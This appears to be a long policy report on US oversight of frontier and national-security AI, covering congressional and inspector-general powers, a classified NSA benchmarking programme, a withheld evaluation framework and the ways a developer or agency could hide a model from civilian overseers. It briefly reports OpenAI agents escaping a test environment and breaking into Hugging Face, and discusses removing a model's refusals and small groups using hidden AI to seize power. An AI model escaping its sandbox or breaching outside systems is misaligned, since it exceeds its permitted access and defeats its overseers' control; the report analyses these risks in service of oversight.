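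The argument has support from Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, and Michael Horowitz, who was a senior Pentagon policy official. In their *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz finds more continuity than change in the memorandum and says that experts from both parties have long wanted humans to stay responsible for military AI. Nguyen thinks the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes the passage on rigorous testing as a departure from earlier guidance.

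EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that NSPM-11 abolished the list of prohibited uses and the minimum safeguards without providing a framework to replace them. It also criticises the memorandum for referring to the privacy of "American citizens", because the Constitution also protects non-citizens in the country. The first criticism is right about the memorandum itself. The governance policy that NSPM-11 ordered could restore some of the safeguards, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

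Horowitz worries instead that a framework of human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks, and he questions whether anyone trusts this White House to do so. Nguyen points out that NSPM-11 does not settle who decides which uses are lawful. He wants Congress to set the limits on domestic surveillance.

A chain of command shows who is responsible when a known system causes harm. It helps much less when the people at the top have chosen to hide a model, since voters cannot hold a president responsible for something they have never heard of. The strength of the administration's argument therefore depends on how good the inspectors outside that chain are.

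### Congress

The House and Senate intelligence committees have the broadest right to information. By law the president must keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant planned ones. Members may read classified material because of the office they hold, but their staff need clearances. The armed services committees oversee the military and receive annual reports on its special access programs.

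By law, the president can limit notice of an especially sensitive covert action to eight congressional leaders. For the most secret military programs, the defence secretary can limit the details to the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee. These leaders and committee members may have no technical adviser with them, so they might not know what to ask next if an official said that a secret model had passed its tests. Agencies also first judge which activities are "significant", and an agency adapting an existing model might consider this routine technical work.

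The committees depend heavily on written reports, and AI now helps write some of them. Congress required about 1,400 reports from the Pentagon in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, according to GAO figures cited in Fortune (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks with Anthropic, said AI could draft a report in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. Saving that time is sensible if many of the reports go unread. But a draft can reflect only the documents officials load into the system, and fewer people may now read those documents closely enough to notice what is missing.

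A committee can also question a developer directly and subpoena the company if it refuses. Unlike a state regulator, a committee can lawfully receive classified answers, although an agency may still tell the company not to give them. Committees rarely issue subpoenas without the majority party's support, so an inquiry into the president's projects is less likely when his party controls the chamber.

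### Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office

Inspectors general audit and investigate their own agencies. The Pentagon's inspector general has staff with security clearances, can examine the department's records and can subpoena documents from contractors. However, the defence secretary may stop an audit that needs operational plans or intelligence material if he decides that national security requires it. The inspector general must report the decision to Congress within 30 days, and the secretary must then explain his reasons. Blocking an audit to keep an AI model hidden would therefore draw some attention to the model.

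President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the one at the Pentagon. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. In December 2025 the Pentagon inspector general's office published a report criticising Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal to discuss a military operation. The office can evidently still criticise its department's leader, but a journalist had already made those messages public, and it would be harder for the office to start investigating an undisclosed AI model.

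GAO belongs to Congress, so the defence secretary cannot halt its audits. GAO can demand agency records and sue for them, unless the president designates the activity as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. It therefore has more power to inspect ordinary military AI than to inspect the intelligence services.

An October 2026 audit provides the best public evidence on the Pentagon's internal supervision of AI. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office responsible for the safe and lawful use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February. By April the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because, officials said, staff were busy with other priorities such as guidance on generative AI.

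This evidence counts against relying on the chain of command alone. Commanders are responsible for AI under the accountability pillar, but most posts in the office meant to support responsible use were empty. The evidence covers staffing and plans, and does not show whether any particular model was safe. GAO can recommend changes but cannot order them. In this audit, it suggested that Congress consider directing the Pentagon to carry out some of GAO's earlier recommendations.

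GAO also reviews purchases. Most recently, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (GAO, 2026) examined 13 AI acquisitions, including some by the Defense Department. Contracts normally give GAO access to a company's related records. The law also requires such access in most prototype agreements worth over $5 million, the type that frontier developers signed in July 2025, but the contracting agency can waive this requirement. GAO could use these rights to trace what a developer had delivered, but not to search the company for a model unrelated to government work. GAO had no permanent head in April 2026, when Brown testified to the Senate as acting comptroller general (*Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, 2026).

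### The test office, the privacy board and the courts

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether military systems work in realistic conditions and reports to Congress every year. The office can see classified data and companies' confidential data held by the Pentagon. But it concentrates on large weapons programmes, and a commercial model on a classified network may not be part of one. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46, arguing that much of its work was redundant. NSPM-11 gave the task of developing standard AI tests to the director of the National Security Agency and the director of national intelligence, who both lead organisations that will use the systems, instead of to this office.

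The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an independent agency with access to classified records, but it covers only measures against terrorism and may not examine covert action. It could ask how an agency used a model to compile a terrorist watch list, but not about a model for breaking into a foreign power's military networks. President Trump removed three of its members in January 2025, leaving one. The board cannot open new investigations without a quorum of three.

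Courts can examine almost anything relevant to a case, but only after someone brings one. A person who challenges secret surveillance must usually show that it has affected them or certainly will, which is hard to prove when the evidence is secret. The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence, which sometimes ends the lawsuit. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court does not depend on anyone suing, because agencies must apply to it for permission to conduct certain kinds of surveillance. It meets in secret and normally hears only the government's side. It may learn how an agency proposes to use AI on intercepted messages, but it has no general duty to check the model.

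These bodies all examine government agencies more readily than developers, and their powers over companies vary.

| Overseer | What it can obtain from a developer |
|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Documents and testimony on any subject within their remit |
| Pentagon's inspector general | Documents needed for an audit or investigation |
| GAO | Records connected with a government contract |
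| Pentagon's test office | Nothing directly; it relies on data the Pentagon holds |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Documents and testimony, if the attorney general agrees to issue a subpoena |
| Courts | Evidence relevant to a case |

An inspector who already has a contract or a complaint to follow can therefore learn a good deal about secret work inside a company. But none of these bodies regularly receives a list of the models a developer has trained. Congressional committees could ask for this, though no law requires them to ask.

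### The October 2026 Senate bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, have proposed making large AI contractors report regularly to the Pentagon. Their bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, would give the defence secretary 180 days to issue regulations for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some other conditions (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

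The companies would have to describe their security measures, identify who has access to model weights and training, and report any cases in which a model had evaded safeguards or acted unprompted. At least every 90 days, they would certify that this information was still accurate and complete. They would have 72 hours to report a national-security incident such as the theft of model weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour after judging it material.

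These duties would fall on the developer, whereas most existing oversight focuses on the agency that uses its models. To conceal a dangerous internal model, a company might have to sign a false certificate. The security argument for the bill is also strong, because a military that relies on a model needs to know if somebody has stolen it or tampered with it. The reports could expose a model that a company was hiding from the government. But they would go to the Pentagon, which is also the customer, so they would not help a civilian overseer find a model that the Pentagon had asked the company to hide unless Congress also obtained them.

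The bill was still a proposal when Vincent described it on 8 October. Its provisions could become law through the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress almost always passes. The act for fiscal year 2026 contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Many promote adoption, such as a section on using commercial AI in military logistics, which Americans for Responsible Innovation praises in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. Others create internal controls, including a steering committee of senior Pentagon officials to shape policy on future AI. That committee may improve the department's own checks, but its members answer to the defence secretary.

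Congress had apparently not finished the next defence act by 2 November, when DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries were still asking lawmakers to use the act to extend a separate cybersecurity law.

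## Classified testing of frontier models and the unpublished US framework

The US government began a programme to test frontier models before their release under section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, three days before NSPM-11. The programme lets federal officials examine models that state regulators and most members of Congress may never have heard of. However, its tests are classified and the White House has not published its rules. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, has the central role, so the programme provides little civilian oversight even though civilian agencies take part.

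### The classified benchmark and the NSA's decision

Section 3(a) of the order, printed in the Federal Register, directs the Treasury, the NSA and the agency that protects civilian federal networks to develop "a classified benchmarking process". A benchmark is a set of tasks that testers use to compare models, and this one measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", which would include finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Section 3 does not mention biological weapons, deception or escape from human control, so even if the scores were published, an overseer would get only some of the information they need.

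The agencies must also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting White House officials and other agencies. The phrase could mean that the director sets the threshold, applies it to each model, or both. Merve Hickok, who runs an AI policy organisation, assumes in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that the director decides on individual models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define "covered frontier model" any further.

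Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company might not learn how its own model scored. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, complained that developers can decline the programme but "can't decline the label", according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. He is right about models already on sale, which the NSA could presumably test as any customer can. But the agency would need a developer's help to test a model that had never left the company, and section 3 gives it no power to demand access. A developer could keep such a model secret from the government and the public by not mentioning it.

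### Early access, trusted partners and the bar on licensing

Section 3(b) orders the agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model under development is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer and the government can then choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. The official purpose is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Early access is sensible because a model that finds software flaws is most useful to defenders if they get it before attackers do. The order gives no criteria for choosing the partners.

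The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", although news reports often describe them as the period before public release. The order sets no deadline for public release. A model could therefore go from its developer to the government and then to a few selected companies without the public ever hearing of it. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump refused to sign it. His adviser David Sacks said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their releases.

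Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without authority from Congress. However, section 3(c) does not limit the government's legal powers outside section 3.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to direct Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to a letter from five senators published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). The department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls four days later. Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's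 request, then released it widely on 9 July.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the programme is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had made much the same argument in June. The episodes are good evidence that developers find the government's requests hard to refuse, but weaker evidence of a fixed rule that every advanced model must pass. Informal pressure can be worse for an overseer than a licensing law, which would normally create a record of applications and refusals that courts and legislators could examine.

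### The framework the White House finished and withheld

On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, which many observers had expected to read. The official said that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already commented on a draft.

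Officials went through the framework with companies the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only companies in the process would receive the details, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner.

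Some of the framework's contents have leaked. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) collects reports that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that present a national-security risk. Someone familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. Several administration officials would run the review together, and developers would submit each model as close to its finished form as possible.

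Under another reported rule, reviewers would keep the model in a secure environment and limit access by the developer's own employees. This could interrupt the internal use of unreleased models, which is hard for regulators to see. It would also leave fewer employees who know what the model can do and might report a problem.

The five senators, all Democrats, sent their letter on the day the White House announced that the framework was complete. They accepted that the government might have had real security reasons to intervene in June, but objected to opaque and unpredictable decisions. They asked nine questions, including which laws the government relies on, whether independent experts can help with the benchmarking, and how a company can challenge a decision. They also asked how officials record any model changes they request from a developer. That question is relevant to undisclosed versions,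 because a change requested by telephone might leave no document. The senators wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

### The freedom-of-information lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. In its *Complaint* (2026), it alleged that neither the public nor Congress had seen the rules. It asked for the text of the framework, the terms of participation, the identity of the participants and the legal basis, but not the classified benchmark or threshold.

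The group also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the order created to coordinate the repair of software flaws. Companies that share information through it appear to depend on legal protections in the cybersecurity law that industry groups wanted Congress to renew in the defence act. Without seeing the clearinghouse's terms, lawmakers would have to decide whether to renew those protections knowing little about the programme that relies on them.

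In mid-September the White House science office released 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found little in them beyond the names of two officials. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy that month but then declined to produce the main documents.

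On 30 October the government gave Protect Democracy a list of 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that they include a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government claimed three exemptions for it:

- Exemption 1 covers properly classified information.
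- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects.
- Exemption 5 covers certain internal government communications, including deliberations and legal advice.

The claim that the framework contains classified information is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The official may have spoken imprecisely, or the document may quote a classified threshold. The government could also have classified it later, since the ordinary classification rules allow this at a senior official's direction, even after someone has requested the document. The claim that the framework is an internal communication is also doubtful, because officials went through it with companies. Courts generally do not let agencies use the exemption for internal deliberations to withhold a policy they have adopted. A judge can read the records in private and decide the dispute, an independent check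 that the tests lack.

### What happened to public evaluations

The government's main AI testing body, now called CAISSI, was known in June as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It had agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Miami Herald reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. According to the Congressional Research Service, the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency, so outsiders depended on what CAISI chose to publish.

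On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, those officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman gave the newspaper a general statement about many agencies contributing to the president's AI agenda.

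A reputable newspaper reported the story, but the government does not seem to have confirmed it. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, took it seriously enough to write to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on 26 June. In the letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he supported the NSA's role in testing and asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

CAISI published at least one evaluation after the reported directive, so the pause was either temporary or incomplete. On 23 July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute released an assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). The assessment includes a chart comparing Kimi K3 with other models on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build a working attack for a given software vulnerability.

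The two earlier evaluations Budd cited were of models from DeepSeek, another Chinese company. The government has a reason to publicise a foreign competitor's weaknesses and owes that company no confidentiality. Three examples are too few to establish a policy, but they suggest that the public may learn more from federal testers about Chinese models than about American models that developers submit in confidence.

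### What outsiders cannot tell

Developers sometimes announce that the government has tested a model. Google, for example, said in July that it had made its 3.5 Flash Cyber model available to the government before release. Without such an announcement, outsiders can only guess whether a model was tested, because what they can observe usually has several possible explanations.

| What the public sees | What may have happened |
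|---|---|
| A model launches with no mention of a federal review | The developer never submitted it; it scored below the threshold; or it passed the threshold and the government raised no objection |
| A developer first releases a model to a small group | The government asked for this; the developer was being cautious; or it was short of computing power |
| No new model appears | There is none; it is unfinished; or the developer or an agency is using it privately |

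A state regulator might learn more about the last case from a developer's confidential summary of internal risks, but section 3 does not require federal officials to tell the state that they have tested the model. Federal officials also do not have to announce that a developer has withdrawn a model or decided never to sell it. An outsider who sees no sign of an unreleased model can therefore infer little about whether the government has tested one.

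The public learned of one unreleased model in July because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan reports that the incident grew out of tests of that model. In August OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident, and two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis. Protect Democracy complains that such evaluators cannot know whether the government tests for the same failure, so they may duplicate its work or leave a gap that each side expects the other to fill.

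### The dispute over secret tests

Hickok, a critic of the secrecy, acknowledges that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. The July assessment of Kimi K3 shows that officials can publish some cyber results safely, but a general score reveals much less than a list of working attacks.

Semafor offers a different defence, arguing that the process is so new that there may be little to hide. It compares AI with the aircraft of the 1920s, which took decades of regulation and research to become safe, and says the programme's practical value is the head start it gives the government in understanding new cyber capabilities. A process this new cannot be expected to produce a mature safety standard within two months, but its newness is a weak reason to withhold a seven-page procedure, since outside experts can correct a new process more easily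 than an established one. The head start also raises the concern, voiced by a critic quoted by the AI Now Institute, that the government could use harmful capabilities that companies build or test.

The main criticism is that no outsider can check whether the government applies its standard consistently. Hickok contrasts the programme with the approval of drugs and vehicles, where regulators publish at least some of their criteria and keep records that courts or independent experts can review. She also objects that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to GAO, Congress's auditor.

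Both omissions are real, though congressional committees and GAO can still ask for the results under their general powers. It is less certain whether the NSA must report the tests to the intelligence committees without being asked, because testing an American company's product may not count as an intelligence activity. Representative Lori Trahan wants to move the work to a civilian agency and is co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership.

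Secrecy also affects companies unequally. Those that have seen the framework can plan their launches around it, while those that haven't may not know whether their models qualify. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the framework published, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Some of these developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. But they may also benefit from their apparent exclusion, because they can release models without a federal review.

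The choice of trusted partners could cause greater unfairness. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but if it did, the public would have no list of partners from which to discover it.

### Which parts need secrecy

The order and the White House's later decisions keep several kinds of information from the public, and the case for secrecy is much stronger for some than for others.

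| Information | Case for secrecy | What officials could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and the attacks they contain | Strong | The skills that the tasks measure |
| A model's detailed results | Strong while flaws remain unrepaired | A summary after release |
| The threshold | Moderate, since a developer could aim just below it | The kind of harm that worries the government |
| Names of trusted partners | Moderate, since thieves could target them | The selection criteria, and names after early access ends |
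| The framework and its legal basis | Weak | Everything except classified details |
| Numbers of models submitted and covered | Weak | Yearly totals |

Experience suggests that officials could name many trusted partners. When Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to its Mythos model in April, the public knew that they included Amazon and Microsoft. A small water company might have more reason to stay anonymous, because criminals could see it as an easy way to reach the model.

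Yearly totals would help most with undisclosed models. Suppose officials reported that developers had submitted 20 models in a year, and the companies confirmed that 16 had gone on sale. Congress would know to ask about the other four, which might be unfinished, abandoned or in private use. Officials could delay publishing the totals if doing so would reveal a company's plans. The totals would still miss any model that a developer chose not to submit, and an agency that commissioned a secret model would have little reason to send it through a voluntary review.

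## What a developer or an agency could keep from civilian overseers

A developer cannot classify its own model, so national-security rules alone do little to help it hide one from civilian overseers. An agency that commissions a model has far more power, because it can classify the project and decide who may learn of it. How much either can hide also depends on the model's stage of development, since most reporting duties don't apply until a company is about to release or deliver a finished model.

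### From the data centre to the latest update

The table follows a single model. It assumes that the model's developer is subject to the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 and does some classified work for the US government.

| Stage | What a civilian overseer normally sees | What secrecy can lawfully remove |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Data centres, power demand and large chip purchases | The customer and purpose of a classified job |
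| Training | In the EU, a notice that a model has passed the computing threshold or will do so | The notice, if one of the Act's exclusions covers the model |
| Testing | The developer's summaries and whatever public testers publish | The government's scores and test tasks |
| Internal use | In California, a confidential quarterly summary of risk assessments | Risks from lawful federal activity, and anything that strictly conflicts with a federal contract |
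| Delivery | A public report on a newly deployed model | Sensitive details, or the whole report if a federal contract strictly conflicts with it |
| Updates | A new report if the developer changes the model substantially | Most facts about a classified version, including changes the agency makes itself |

Secrecy keeps the least information from overseers at the start of development, mainly because they receive so little then anyway. Neither California's law nor the EU's requires a developer to account regularly for all its chips. Under AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins training a large enough model, but it does not have to announce the training run. The EU's notice requirement is more useful. The European Commission's *Article 52* also lets the Commission designate a model that nobody reported, provided it knows the model exists,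 and requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to commercial confidentiality.

Part of this gap is unrelated to national security, because the Act's research exclusion covers an unfinished model whoever the customer is. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes such models until they reach the market. The boundary is less clear once employees start using the model for ordinary work. The European Commission's *General FAQ* takes the view that the Act can apply to a model used in internal processes if those processes are essential to a product or service for others, or affect people's rights in the Union. A model that writes most of a chatbot's code might be essential to the chatbot or merely convenient, and a company that did not want to report the model would have reason to claim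 the latter.

At the testing stage, the NSA can classify its own measurement of a model's hacking skill, but a regulator can still ask the developer for its measurement of the same skill, which belongs to the developer.

An overseer loses the most visibility after a model is delivered. With Claude Gov, even the developer could no longer see what its model was doing. The agency's copy and the public version may change separately, so tests of the public version become less informative about the agency's copy over time. SB 53 addresses part of this problem by adding the computing used for later tuning to that used for the original training run, so a tuned version of a very large model is still covered, however little computing the tuning took. But the provision mentions only changes that the developer makes, so tuning by an agency would probably fall outside it.

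### What the US government may classify

Under Executive Order 13526, officials can classify information only if the government owns or controls it, produced it, or had it produced. The order defines "information" with the same limit, so the limit applies to everything else the order permits.

If a company trains a model with its own money and sells access to the public, the order does not allow officials to classify the model, its existence or the company's own test results. An agency would not gain that power by buying an ordinary licence, because it gets the use of a copy and the company keeps what it knows. If the agency trained its copy further on secret intelligence reports, or paid the company to do so, it would have produced something new and could classify the altered weights. The original model would remain unclassified.

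The word "control" leaves the most room for argument, since the order does not define it. An agency might say that it controls a privately trained model because its contract gives it exclusive rights or a veto over release. That argument is reasonable for a model that nobody else may use, but poor for a commercial model whose updates now need the agency's approval under NSPM-11, because that approval covers only the system the agency uses.

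The order also restricts the reasons for secrecy. Officials may not classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. They also may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. An agency therefore could not lawfully classify a model to hide a breach of SB 53 from California. But if the model also had a real military use, the agency could classify it for that reason, and California would still not hear about the breach.

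People who lawfully hold classified information and think it should not be secret are "encouraged and expected" to challenge its status. Their agency must protect them from retribution and offer an impartial review. They can then appeal to a panel of senior officials from several departments, the National Archives and the intelligence director's office. Officials who knowingly or negligently classify something in violation of the order can lose their authority to classify or their jobs. The Information Security Oversight Office also considers complaints from people outside the government, so a state regulator could ask it to look into a doubtful claim of secrecy.

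These checks are useful against an overzealous official but much weaker against a cabinet secretary who wants the secrecy, because the whole process takes place inside the executive branch and the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. Overseers also cannot complain about a project they don't know exists.

Officials may also classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something new that needs protection. A complete list of the models an intelligence agency uses could therefore be secret even if each model on it were well known.

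### The special rule for nuclear data

A separate law, the Atomic Energy Act, governs nuclear information and allows the government to classify purely private work. The Act's category of "Restricted Data" covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the nuclear material they need, and the use of that material to produce energy. According to eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), only the energy secretary or the deputy secretary can classify information that a private person generated without a government contract, and must do so in writing. The Energy Department must then publish a notice in the Federal Register, but the notice need not give any details.

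A general-purpose model is not Restricted Data merely because it can answer physics questions, since the regulations presume that basic science is unclassified, along with most information about civilian power reactors. But they define classified matter as anything, physical or electronic, that "contains or reveals" classified information. If a model could produce a detailed and accurate weapon design, the department might argue that its weights were classified matter, even if a company had trained it only for its own customers. This would be a novel use of the rules, and a court might ask whether billions of numbers "contain" a design that the model produces only in response to the right prompt.

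People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm the technical accuracy of nuclear information in open publications, so a cleared employee would probably also refuse to tell an overseer whether such a model's design would work. The public would, however, learn from the Federal Register notice that the department had classified some private work. The ordinary classification rules require no such notice. The nuclear regulations also prohibit using secrecy to withhold information that concerns only public health and safety or the environment. That prohibition might cover a report that a model had escaped its operators' control, if someone could separate the report from the nuclear details.

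### What 5 per cent of the chips could train

An overseer might leave a developer's classified computing alone if it were only a small share of the total. A hypothetical developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. It uses 5 per cent of them for 90 days of training, during which they run at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed.

5,000 chips × 10^15 operations a second × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 operations

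The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, which place it in the systemic-risk category. The 5,000 chips would reach that figure after about 58 days. They would not reach California's threshold of 10^26 in the 90 days. Doing so would take about 32 per cent of the developer's chips over that period, or the original 5,000 chips for about 19 months. If the chips were about 6.4 times as fast, the same 5 per cent would reach California's threshold in 90 days.

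Even a small share of a company's computing power can be enough to train a model that EU law would place in its most heavily regulated category. A regulator who agreed to ignore 5 per cent of it could therefore miss such a model, and the amount ignored would grow as the company bought more chips.

But a legal threshold is a rough guide to what a model can do. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. A new model trained on the unexamined chips would have used slightly less computing than GPT-4, which is now far behind the frontier. Better training methods would make the new model more capable than GPT-4, though probably not a match for the leading models of 2026. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) also object to computing thresholds, arguing that a model built narrowly for a military purpose can be more effective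 at its task than a general one, and that AI companies were already tuning commercial models on military data. A law that covers only enormous training runs would miss a narrow military model built from scratch.

The unexamined chips matter more if the developer starts from a frontier model it already has, because removing the model's refusals or training it for one kind of hacking would take only a fraction of the computing in the example. The EU and California both count computing cumulatively, so the computing used to train the original model would normally put the adapted version over their thresholds. The overseer's difficulty would be finding out that the adapted version exists.

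The arithmetic is not evidence that anyone has trained a model, because the chips might have spent all 90 days answering an agency's prompts. The electronic challenges that Belfield describes would not settle the matter, because the developer has already admitted that the chips are busy and declined to explain why.

### When a developer overstates the secret part of its work

A developer with one classified contract might tell regulators that it cannot discuss a whole family of models. The classification rules give it some scope for this, because cleared employees with no authority to classify anything themselves may still carry security markings over from a classified document into a new one that restates its contents. If they apply the markings too broadly, the company will accumulate documents that it appears unable to share.

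However, the same rules give a regulator several ways to test the claim. Anyone who copies classification markings into a new document must be identifiable by name or a personal identifier. The document must show which portions are classified, and the writer should put the classified material in a separate annex where practicable. A regulator who receives nothing can therefore ask for the unclassified portions, and ask the agency whether the company has described the contract correctly. SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

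The company's leaders, its lawyers and its security office would have to know that the claim was exaggerated. Many engineers would know about the hidden model, most of them from working on it as an ordinary project. Any of these people could object, and an employee who reported work that was never classified would not break the secrecy rules. But an employee who believed the company's account might stay silent for fear of prosecution. California's protection for people who report catastrophic risks is also narrow. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and legislators removed contractors from it, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. Other employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

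### When an agency places a project inside a developer

An agency that starts a secret project can also decide who hears about it. An official with written authority to classify information would have to approve the secrecy, and cleared engineers would have to do the work. Someone at the AI developer would have to release the chips and the model weights, though perhaps without knowing what they were for.

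The agency could seek the extra protection of a special access program, but unless the president authorises someone else, only the heads of four departments, the attorney general, the director of national intelligence and their principal deputies can create one. They must keep such programs to a minimum and review each one every year. A mid-ranking officer could not lawfully set one up alone, which protects against a rogue project but not against one that the department's head wants.

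Few people in the company would be able to object. The safety team, the compliance lawyers and most of the board might not know about a classified model, so they could sign reports to California or Brussels that left it out and believe the reports were accurate. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would probably protect them, so a regulator who later found the model might have nobody to penalise.

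The cleared engineers could challenge the classification, or take their concerns to an inspector general or a congressional committee through secure channels. If officials disagreed with them, they would risk their careers and clearances, regardless of any rules against retribution. They also might see nothing wrong, because an engineer who adapts a model to find flaws in a foreign power's networks may reasonably think the work is lawful and useful, and may not know that nobody has tested the model for other dangers.

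### When the leaders of both cooperate

When a company's leaders and an agency's officials cooperate, neither acts as a check on the other. Normally, a regulator who suspected a developer of exaggerating could ask the agency, and an agency that wanted to hide a project would need the consent of executives with their own legal duties. If both want secrecy, a regulator who questions either will get the same account, and the two can also write a contract that overrides parts of SB 53.

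The leaders of a developer and an agency could not keep a secret training project to themselves, because they would normally need engineers to do the training, and probably security and contracting staff. Federal overseers would keep their legal rights, including the intelligence committees' right to be told of significant intelligence activities. A contract cannot authorise a crime, and officials could not lawfully use classification to conceal one.

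This situation is the most relevant to the fear that a small group might use AI to seize or keep power, because the group would have exclusive access to a model and control over who could examine it. Legal limits also help least here, because a ban on hiding lawbreaking has little effect if the people who must apply it are breaking the law. The remaining protection depends on subordinates who are willing to refuse orders or report their superiors.

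### Ordinary company secrecy

A developer can keep a model secret without a contract or a security marking by training it and not announcing it. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* estimates that in early 2026, models known only to the staff of the leading AI companies were about two months ahead of the best public ones. Companies often have good reasons for the delay, since they need time to teach a new model to refuse harmful requests and to make it cheaper to run. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later.

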